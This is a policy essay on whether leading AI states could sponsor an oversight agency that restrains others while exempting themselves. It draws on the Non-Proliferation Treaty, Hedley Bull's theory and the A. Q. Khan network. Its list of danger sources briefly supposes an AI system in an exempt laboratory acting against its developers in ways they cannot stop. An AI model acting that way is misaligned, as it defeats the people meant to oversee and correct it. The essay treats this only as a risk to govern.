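# Great-power sponsorship of AI oversight that restrains others and exempts the sponsors

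## What it means for leading states to police AI in others but not in themselves

Great-power sponsorship of AI oversight means that the states leading in AI set up an international body to keep dangerous AI from others, but the body does not oversee their own most advanced work. The best-known older version in arms control is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires nuclear inspections of every member except five states. For AI, the idea came closer to practice in 2026, when the United States and China held talks on keeping the technology from non-state actors, meaning people, companies, and criminal or terrorist groups acting without a government's authority.

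Suppose states A and B, rivals that lead the world in AI, set up an agency to oversee it. They are its sponsors because they founded it, pay for it and make the threats that compel others to obey. The agency restrains every non-state actor and every state that is not a sponsor (a third party), but it neither inspects nor limits the AI programmes inside A and B (the exempt programmes). If a laboratory in a third country wants to train a very large model, the agency sends inspectors and may forbid it, even though A's best laboratory can train a model ten times larger without notifying the agency.

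Two is a realistic number of rivals. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world "currently bipolar". By his count, the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. Compute (the specialised chips and processing that train and run AI) was even more concentrated. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the combined capacity of linked AI chips, and China had about 15 percent. These figures are more than a year old, so they are better evidence of the overall distribution than of today's exact shares.

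That concentration is what makes the scheme look feasible, since two governments acting together could withhold most of what a newcomer needs. But it also means that an agency inspecting every cluster outside the two countries would, on the May 2025 figures, have seen about a tenth of the world's capacity. (Not every American or Chinese cluster would belong to an exempt programme, so a tenth is a floor.)

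The exempt programmes would largely be corporate ones. Segal points out that private firms, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now drive AI innovation more than any public body does. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A company would be restrained as a non-state actor unless its home government vouched for it. Segal thinks the Communist Party is plainly in command of China's firms, but he considers it an open question whether firms or the state govern AI in the United States. A sponsor that vouches for a laboratory it does not control may be unable to guarantee the laboratory's conduct.

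### Condominium, and what Hedley Bull held against it

In law, a condominium is a territory that two states rule jointly. *The Anarchical Society* (1977), by the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, applies the word to great powers, listing "a great power concert or condominium" as one of six roles they can play in keeping international order. In Bull's broader account, quoted in an essay for E-International Relations, great powers manage their relations with one another and "exploit their preponderance" over everyone else, together or alone. A condominium combines the two. Applied to a dangerous technology, it means that rival great powers jointly manage the danger and set rules for others that they do not fully accept for themselves.

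Bull did not think this double standard disqualified the arrangement. The memorial volume *Remembering Hedley* reprints his 1971 essay "Order vs Justice in International Society", where he defines international order as a pattern that sustains the elementary goals of coexistence among states, which are limiting violence, honouring undertakings and respecting one another's jurisdiction. Great powers supply some of that order, he wrote, by imposing their "joint will" on others from time to time, "at the price of systematic injustice to the rights of smaller states and nations". His example was the UN Charter, whose system of collective security cannot operate against the great powers that helped to write it. He also left open whether justice sometimes requires treating nuclear and non-nuclear states differently. According to Hoffmann's *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*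 (1986), Bull held that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons must sometimes come before demands for justice.

Bull worried more that great powers confuse their own interest with order. In the 1971 essay he noted that Western writers often say "order" when they mean arrangements that embody the West's preferred values, and that the court of Louis XVI and the Jacobins had different ideas of order. Hoffmann quotes a later lecture in which Bull called states "notoriously self-serving in their policies" and said that others rightly suspect them when they claim to act for the whole international community. In his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles", Bull concluded that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was fit for the role. He thought both were absorbed in their own domestic affairs, too little dependent on the world economy, and inclined to believe that good intentions remove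 the threat posed by superior power.

In AI, the confusion could do damage in two ways. A sponsor might put a commercial competitor's programme on the restrained list and call this a safety measure. That would be unfair and would lose the agency support, but it need not make a catastrophe more likely. The second error is worse. A sponsor might fail to see the danger in its own laboratory because the laboratory is its own, and the agency would have no right to inspect it. Bull's last complaint in 1980, about good intentions, fits this case closely. He also blamed the superpowers' constant nuclear build-up for encouraging other states to want the bomb, so he thought the conduct of exempt programmes affected how well the rules for everyone else could hold.

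Bull himself believed that great powers have a larger stake than other states in preserving international society. A government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its own cities has selfish reasons to prevent one anywhere, so a sponsor's self-interest can also serve international order. One way to tell whether it does is to check whether programmes are restrained or exempted according to how dangerous they are or who owns them. In the pure two-list arrangement, it depends on who owns them.

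### Why exemption attracts sponsors

In a 1961 passage quoted in *Remembering Hedley*, Bull described an arms control agreement as "the striking of a bargain" and warned against mistaking it for a solution. He thought bargains can emerge when a proposal advances the interests of both sides and injures neither. The American strategist Thomas Schelling, whose work Bull admired, similarly argued that a bargain is possible wherever some range of outcomes leaves both parties better off than no agreement.

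Consider A and B again, with A somewhat ahead, and suppose first that someone proposes limits on both. A would give up the chance to extend its lead, and B the chance to close it. Each would need to check on the other, so inspectors would enter the laboratories that hold the most valuable secrets, and each state would worry that the inspectors would pass those secrets to their own governments. If only one cheated, the other would fall behind in the technology that both regard as decisive. Each can therefore see how it might lose from the limits, even though both might be safer with them.

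Now suppose the proposal is to deny the capability to everyone else. A and B both gain, because fewer people could attack them with it and fewer states could catch up. Neither has to open its laboratories to inspection, and the gap between them stays the same. Almost any version of the deal therefore falls within Schelling's range. Third parties lose, but they have no part in the negotiation, and the deal only has to avoid harming A and B.

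In practice, the sponsors' sacrifices are only roughly equal. A sponsor gives up more by agreeing to jointly deny other countries advanced AI if its companies earn more abroad or its allies have promising programmes of their own. Convergence Analysis, a research group, observes in a post on AI governance strategy that nuclear weapons have a single use, whereas advanced AI would be general-purpose and could improve medicine and economic productivity. A third country denied a frontier model may therefore lose a good deal of growth, not just a weapon, and it will resist accordingly.

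### Acute risk, and what it would take to end it

Acute risk is the ongoing chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in the present period. It ends when that chance is negligible and will stay so. This standard comes from Convergence Analysis, which argues that AI governance should aim for "existential security", a state in which existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something equally permanent) is negligible either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. The group calls such a state an endgame, and uses "theory of victory" for an endgame combined with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

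Convergence Analysis sets a demanding standard. It asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which means a yearly risk in the tenths or hundredths of a percent. The group argues that a risk of this kind, if it persists at any appreciable level, becomes a near certainty given enough time. That is its answer to the objection that risk management never finishes and that governments live with small risks all the time. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ and the average wait is 1/*p* years. At 1 percent a year, the average wait is a century, and the chance of a century without catastrophe is about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

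By this measure the nuclear case remains unfinished. The group reasons that mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other after being attacked, works only to the extent that the nuclear powers behave rationally, an assumption Bull also distrusted. Preventing the spread of a weapon therefore does not by itself end the danger from it. The endgame must also not lock in an obviously bad future. A world in which one government used AI to rule everyone else indefinitely would fail this second condition, even if its risk of extinction were very low.

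### Five sources of danger

Convergence Analysis names loss of control and catastrophic misuse among the threats from AI, and racing as a pressure on those who develop it. For an arrangement that treats actors differently according to who they are, those headings are too coarse. The same accident falls under different rules in a sponsor's laboratory and in a third country's. Sorting by actor gives five sources:

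1. Non-state misuse. A terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone person uses AI to carry out an attack that would otherwise have been beyond them, for instance with a pathogen or against a power grid.
2. Third-party programmes. A state that is not a sponsor builds dangerous AI, and then uses it badly or loses control of it.
3. Loss of control in a sponsor's programme. An AI system in an exempt laboratory acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.
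4. War or racing between sponsors. Each fears that the other will gain a decisive lead, so each cuts safety work to go faster, or one attacks before the lead becomes permanent.
5. A sponsor's abuse of its own lead. The programme works as its owners intend, and they use it to dominate other states or their own citizens.

An agency that restrains only others directly addresses non-state misuse and third-party programmes, but it has no inspectors in its sponsors' own programmes, where the rest of the danger arises. A similar gap was easier to accept with nuclear weapons in one respect. As Convergence Analysis notes, a state developing the bomb did not have to fear that losing control of it would cause an existential accident, so the danger in an exempt arsenal lay in somebody's decision to use it. An exempt AI programme could cause a catastrophe that nobody in the sponsor government chose.

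How much the gap matters depends on each source's share of the total risk, and much of the disagreement about such an agency is about those shares. While the yearly probabilities are small, the total is roughly their sum. If each of the five sources carried a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the total would be 1 percent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) Complete success against non-state misuse and third-party programmes would then leave 0.6 percent. The average wait for a catastrophe would lengthen from 100 years to about 167, and the chance of a century without one would rise from 37 percent to about 55. That would be worth doing for the lives saved, but the acute risk would continue. If non-state and third-party actors instead accounted for 0.95 of the 1 percent, the same success would leave 0.05 percent and an average wait of 2,000 years, and the agency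 would have nearly ended the acute risk.

The sum also wrongly treats the sources as separate. Convergence Analysis points out that a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied, and that thieves may target the first very powerful systems if their developers do not publish them. An exempt laboratory with poor security can therefore end up supplying non-state actors, however closely the agency watches everyone else. Denial to third parties could also change the race between the two sponsors. With nobody close behind, they might feel able to slow down, or they might equally speed up because they see the whole prize as lying between the two of them.

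### What to ask of each arrangement

Precedents and proposals differ in their details, but five questions make them comparable. Whom do the rules bind? Whom do they exempt? Do they control a material, a machine, a kind of knowledge or a finished weapon? How is compliance checked? Did the danger from the exempt programmes shrink, stay the same or grow while the sponsors policed everyone else?

A 1945 plan recounted by Convergence Analysis shows how oversight that exempts its sponsor works. Shortly after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to insist on disarmament "everywhere except in the United States", or at least in every country that would not join it in a close military alliance. The plan would have left America alone with the bomb and backed controls on bombs and uranium with force, including "one or two wars"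 if necessary. Russell meant the exemption to last only until an international authority existed to take over the American bombs. No such authority was created, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. No outside body limited the American programme, and both countries went on to develop the hydrogen bomb. Convergence Analysis judges that the hydrogen bomb and the expansion of the two arsenals first made nuclear weapons an existential risk.

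## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection for everyone except five states

By the end of 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. American leaders expected many more to follow. President Kennedy had said at a press conference in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. To hold the number at five, the two superpowers drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) together during the Cold War, and they exempted themselves from its inspections. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so we can now judge it by more than half a century of results.

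### How two rivals came to table the same draft

In the 1950s both superpowers shared nuclear technology to win and keep client states. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) traces the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology abroad, to Soviet attempts to shame Washington in front of other countries. Moscow then tried to outdo the Americans with its own sharing programme. Eventually the two governments saw that sharing could weaken their hold over their clients, and they cooperated on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, to limit that risk.

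After the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook NATO, the Eisenhower administration also began to share part of its nuclear arsenal with European allies. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of new work on nuclear history, the historian Leopoldo Nuti recalls that American control over some of these weapons became dangerously weak, as a congressional committee discovered when it inspected bases in Europe in 1960.

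Moscow cared most about preventing a West German bomb. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said the treaty was aimed at West Germany. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension, but a West German one "would definitely evoke the danger of World War III". Washington's concern was broader. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war that an ally started could destroy the United States, and France had already shown that a friendly nuclear power would not necessarily take American advice.

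The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews, which Moscow feared would give West Germans a say in firing the weapons. Washington let the plan lapse, and the negotiators agreed to forbid nuclear states from transferring weapons or control over them. American bombs could stay on German soil as long as Americans controlled them. On 24 August 1967, the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed who would inspect Western Europe.

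The other states had not written the text, but they had some leverage because the superpowers needed their signatures. The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble and had no time limit. By the time the treaty opened for signature, the non-nuclear states had obtained an article committing all parties to negotiate on disarmament, a conference every five years to review progress, and a term of 25 years. They also obtained stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear power. For many governments, the main benefit was probably that their neighbours would give up the bomb at the same time. Where that was not enough, the superpowers bribed and threatened some of their client states into signing.

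### Where the treaty draws the line

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified by a little over two years. India, which tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The definition does not depend on how many warheads a state holds, how carefully it guards them or whether it threatens its neighbours. An AI treaty on the same pattern would exempt whoever had trained a sufficiently powerful model by a chosen date, however dangerous their later models were.

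In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers terrorist groups as well as governments. They also promise not to help any non-nuclear state make a bomb. They may still help one another make weapons, so the United States could go on assisting Britain. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons.

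Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five nuclear states have no such duty at home, but like every other party they may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. In return, Article IV affirms every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to cooperate in spreading it.

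Only Article VI addresses the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. It commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. By contrast, Article III required the original non-nuclear parties to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and to bring them into force within eighteen months of starting.

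Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five can veto any attempt to end its exemption. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X also set the 25-year term and allowed the parties to extend the treaty, which they did indefinitely in 1995.

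### How the agency checks a non-nuclear state

The procedure combines physical measurement with diplomacy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the measurement, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the diplomacy.

1. Declaration. The state tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it.
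2. Material accounting. Each facility records what it receives, ships and holds, and periodically measures its actual stock against its books.
3. Inspection. IAEA inspectors take their own measurements, check the layout of the plant, and use cameras and seals to watch material between visits.
4. Report to the Board. Findings go to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen seats belong to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms.
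5. Referral to the Security Council. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its undertakings, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA itself can do neither.

Enforcement of the treaty ultimately falls to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are the same five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states and exempts from its inspection requirement. Each has a veto, so any of them can block action against itself or a friendly state.

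The accounting depends on what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 90. Its books should show 70 kilograms left. The inspectors measure 61. The material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 100 + 60 − 90 − 61 = 9 kilograms,

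which is more than a significant quantity. If the standard error of all the measurements together is 1 kilogram, the gap is nine times as large as the error. Either someone has made a serious mistake in the books, or somebody has removed enough for a bomb.

Theft is harder to detect at bigger plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 percent, that error is 80 kilograms. For inspectors to keep the rates of false alarms and missed thefts to 5 percent each, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or about 260 kilograms, which is enough for more than thirty bombs. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on annual totals at such a plant. They take stock more often and depend heavily on cameras, seals and continuous measurement.

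Accounting also works only for material the agency knows about. Baker finds that the original system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although each of these weapons programmes was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close despite inspections, which led governments to adopt the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and much easier access to suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure by the strengthened system. He adds that inspectors still rely on national intelligence services for tips about where to look, so the agency depends on the goodwill of the states with the best spies and satellites.

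Iran's case shows that the IAEA can detect violations and verify a settlement but has no means of making a sponsor keep its side of that settlement. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA inspected and found violations, its Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in a 2015 agreement with six powers, and as Wasil and colleagues recount, it was still complying when the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then began to breach the limits. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran has since refused inspectors access to those sites, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

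### Inspections by invitation, and a club of exporters

The five nuclear-weapon states do allow some inspections. Each has a "voluntary-offer" agreement with the IAEA; Britain's came into force first, in 1978, and China's last, in 1989. Each state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, leaves out any it considers sensitive for national security, and may remove facilities later. With its limited budget, the agency chooses a few from the list to inspect.

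These agreements grew out of commercial concerns. During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose their secrets, while American and British competitors were exempt. In December 1967, President Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear facilities to inspection, except those with direct national security significance. The offer spread the burden of inspection a little more evenly, but inspectors would learn nothing about the arsenals. An AI sponsor could easily do the same by admitting inspectors to data centres that run customer-service software but not to the laboratory training its most capable model.

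India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The members agree on lists of material and equipment that they will export only under safeguards. The rules are not a treaty, and members decide by consensus. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but in 2008 they made an exception for India at the United States' urging.

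Gheorghe thinks that control of supply explains much of the treaty's success. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she treats the spread of the bomb as the outcome of a market with suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the states that block sales. Without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter, competition between them rises, and would-be nuclear states can shop around. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union together closed that route. In this part of the regime the sponsors did bear a cost, because their own companies lost sales. (The private network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later found a way around the exporters' club.)

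### Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion

Scholars have usually described the NPT either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to go without the bomb, or as a grand bargain, in which most states gave it up willingly in exchange for benefits. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that neither account is complete without the other. Their model is a game between the superpowers and the states that might acquire the bomb. Most of those states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo the bomb if they expect others to do the same. A few want it whatever the others do. The superpowers can coerce those few, but doing so takes considerable resources.

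Suppose, using invented numbers, that thirty states could build a bomb, that stopping any one of them takes the superpowers 1 unit of effort, and that a world without new nuclear states is worth 10 units of effort to them. Coercing all thirty would take 30 units, so the superpowers would give up. If twenty-seven comply willingly, stopping the rest takes only 3. But the twenty-seven comply because they trust the superpowers to stop the other three. If a few determined states built a bomb, their neighbours would start to reconsider, and the effort required would rise again.

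The superpowers also have to trust each other, because if one restrains its allies while the other quietly arms its own, the first is left at a disadvantage. Each therefore enforces the rule only as long as the other does. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" rather than cooperation. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in Maddux's forum that they use the word because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and carried it out at the expense of particular states. Coe and Vaynman argue that the collusion began only in the 1960s because each superpower had until then seen advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. France's independence within NATO and China's quarrel with Moscow changed the superpowers' minds.

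Coe and Vaynman's evidence is the record of the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. Nuti criticizes the theory but thinks they document the superpowers' collusion well. The superpowers responded together to suspicious activity, pressed reluctant states to sign, and avoided giving aid or reassurance to aspiring nuclear states. Coe and Vaynman infer from the theory that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

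Nuti doubts their account of the cause. He thinks the superpowers were already moving towards a settlement in Europe because each could now destroy the other, and that restraining West Germany was part of that settlement. On his reading, proliferation policy followed from wider strategy and gave way to it. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, because West Germany had by then signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington was inconsistent too. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

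The two views differ on how long joint policing of AI would last. Coe and Vaynman's view implies that Washington and Beijing could sustain it as long as both found powerful third parties troublesome, while Nuti's implies that it would last only until one of them needed an ally more than it needed the rule. The record of Israel, India and Pakistan seems to favour Nuti, since all three kept their weapons and kept, or later regained, the friendship of at least one sponsor. If the invented example were about AI, fewer than twenty-seven of the thirty countries would probably comply willingly, because a country denied advanced AI would lose growth as well as a weapon. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers in Maddux, asks whether a model built for two superpowers applies to a world with only one, and whether it can show if China would want the same kind of collusion that the Soviet Union did.

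### Other reasons why few states built the bomb

The treaty may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) looks for the causes of proliferation in a state's security, and opens by quoting a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." A country without threats gives up very little by signing. If most signatories resembled Brazil as he saw it, the treaty recorded their preferences more than it changed them.

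Unlike Brazil, West Germany faced the Soviet army across a land border, and it explored getting nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that American protection alone did not stop it, and that Washington also had to threaten to withdraw that protection. The historian Francis Gavin, whose work several reviewers in Maddux discuss, holds more generally that the United States has tried since 1945 to keep both friends and enemies from having independent nuclear forces, through treaties, coercion and security guarantees. On this view, the NPT was one of several tools in an American policy that predated it.

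These explanations overlap more than their authors' disagreements suggest. A superpower that threatens to abandon its ally is carrying out its part of the collusion, and a cartel of suppliers makes the threat more effective by leaving the ally nowhere else to buy. Only the security explanation really conflicts with the others, and it is hard to tell which is right because the states that signed early were often those with the least reason to want a bomb. An explanation that fits the 1960s may also fit later cases badly, since the technology has become easier to obtain and the strategic environment has changed since 1945, as Kaplow (2024) points out in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*.

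For an AI agency, the lesson is that inspections may account for only part of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. American troops in Germany and security guarantees to Japan gave those countries a substitute for the weapons they renounced. Nobody has worked out what comparable substitute an AI agency's sponsors would offer, though shared access to their own models is an obvious candidate. Even the nuclear substitutes may be weakening. Bell (2023) argues that every factor behind the success of American nonproliferation policy is in decline, and that the United States will have to offer more to secure future deals and will find them harder to uphold.

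### Few new nuclear states, and thousands more warheads

The treaty has done well at its aim of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. More than thirty states have explored building them at some time, and nine have them today. Besides the original five, these are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left. South Africa built a small arsenal in secret, dismantled it and then joined. The total of nine in 2026 is well below the 15 or 20 nuclear powers that Kennedy warned there could be by 1975.

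That only nine states have the bomb is less remarkable than Kennedy's forecast makes it look, because he was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and forecasts of that time gave more weight to which countries could build a bomb than to which ones wanted to. Nine should be compared with the number of states that would have built one without the treaty, which nobody can observe. That number could be ten or thirty. Still, the pressure on West Germany and South Africa's reversal make it hard to believe that it would have been nine without the treaty too.

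The exempt states' combined arsenal kept growing for almost two decades after 1968. Historical estimates put the world's stock of warheads that year at a little under 40,000, nearly all of them American or Soviet. By the peak in 1986 the total had reached between 64,000 and 70,000, depending on whether one counts retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet arsenal had roughly quadrupled, while the American one had shrunk somewhat from its own peak in 1967. The total then fell fast, and by January 2025 it was less than a third of the 1968 figure. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an AFP report, cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of 12,241 warheads that month, 90 percent of them American or Russian.

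Successful policing of third parties did not by itself restrain the treaty's sponsors. They added 25,000 or more warheads in the eighteen years after they opened it for signature, and the danger they themselves posed grew while the regime worked more or less as designed. Warheads are an imperfect measure of that danger, because a crisis between two states with 1,000 warheads each could be more likely to end in war than one between two states with 30,000 each, if the smaller forces were easier to destroy in a surprise attack.

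### Whether the rules widened to bind the sponsors

A defender of the treaty can object to ending the account in 1986. Powerful states may accept only unequal rules at first. Once those rules exist, inspectors gain experience, governments get used to intrusive inspections, and the states without an exemption can hold the sponsors to their written promises. An AI agency could likewise begin by restraining others and bring its sponsors in later. The nuclear record gives this argument some support, but the important limits on the sponsors came from outside the treaty's own institutions and procedures.

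Article VI did become more specific. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it obliges states to conclude disarmament negotiations, not merely hold them. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. By then, however, the other parties had given up their best means of pressure, which was the option of refusing to renew the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and received a set of principles and a programme of work, including a ban on nuclear tests that would bind everyone alike. States concluded the test ban in 1996, and a worldwide network of some 300 sensor stations can detect explosions, but Baker judges that the ban is not on course to enter into force.

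The real limits on nuclear arsenals came from agreements between Washington and Moscow. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two governments would begin talks on limiting strategic weapons, and the first agreements followed in 1972. Baker observes that verification started weak and became stronger. Under some of the early agreements, each side only watched the other by satellite. Later they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and then of long-range missiles, which were more sensitive. Under START I, which came into force in 1994, each side could inspect the other at short notice and station inspectors permanently outside certain facilities. Wasil and colleagues note that these inspectors could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty.

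That is much more intrusion than anyone would have predicted in 1968, and it shows that sponsors can open their most secret programmes. Article VI of the NPT probably helped start the first talks and gave officials who favoured arms control an argument to use at home. But the arsenals kept growing through the 1970s and early 1980s, while the treaty was in force and its review conferences were meeting. The deep cuts came when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the Cold War ended. The inspectors at an American missile base were Russians checking on behalf of Russia, and non-nuclear states such as Sweden and Mexico had no right to inspect. The two superpowers restrained each other because each feared the other's missiles, a reason they would have had even without the non-nuclear states.

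Limits of this kind last only as long as both sponsors want them. New START, the last of the series, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from 2011. Wasil and colleagues report that inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, that Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance. Russia later offered to extend the limits for a year. In January, Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, urged Washington to accept and to pair the extension with verification. The treaty expired the following month without a successor.

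The parties to the NPT met in New York that spring for their five-yearly review. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks over a final document that had shrunk to eight pages. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said he would not put it forward because there was no consensus. He said a very important reason was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the paragraph. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. It was the third such failure in a row, and Viet called it "disastrous for this regime".

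Observers disagree about how far disarmament explains the failure. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes it to differing views on that subject. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, instead blames a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022, and would like future conferences not to focus on such disputes. Goodman seems right that Iran was the immediate cause in 2026, but each of the disputes he lists involved a sponsor protecting itself or a friend. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

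The treaty remains in force, and the inspections of non-nuclear states do not depend on a final document. But the review process has little power left to bring the sponsors under common rules. Geo News reports that an earlier version of the 2026 text called directly on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START. The drafters removed that call before Viet withdrew the document.

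## Resolution 1540: the Security Council's law against non-state weapons programmes

The NPT binds governments, but by the late 1990s A. Q. Khan's private network was selling most of what a nuclear weapons programme needs. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. It is the closest precedent for an AI rule aimed at such actors, and it does not limit the weapons that states hold.

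### What A. Q. Khan sold, and to whom

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's gas-centrifuge programme, which spun uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) traces his network to the 1970s, when he acquired secret designs in Europe, some of them by theft, and began buying parts there for Pakistan. He later used the same contacts to export.

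Iran became Khan's first major customer in 1987. In a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Khan's partner B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, said he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995. He said an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. North Korea is thought to have received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). An intermediary also offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap.

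Libya wanted far more and ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Each had about 100 different components, so the network had to make or buy roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Libya also received drawings of almost an entire warhead. The design appeared to be one China had tested in 1966, and Albright and Hinderstein think the documents confirm reports that China helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the early 1980s. The most dangerous documents Khan offered therefore probably originated in the weapons programme of one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

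### A factory that broke no rule

Many of the Libyan parts came from SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told the firm that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant, supervised the work and took back each drawing when the component was finished. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk from his office computer.

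American and British intelligence officers followed one of the factory's shipments through Dubai to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. On 4 October 2003 the authorities diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. They missed a consignment of Turkish-made parts, which went on to Libya aboard the same ship. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December.

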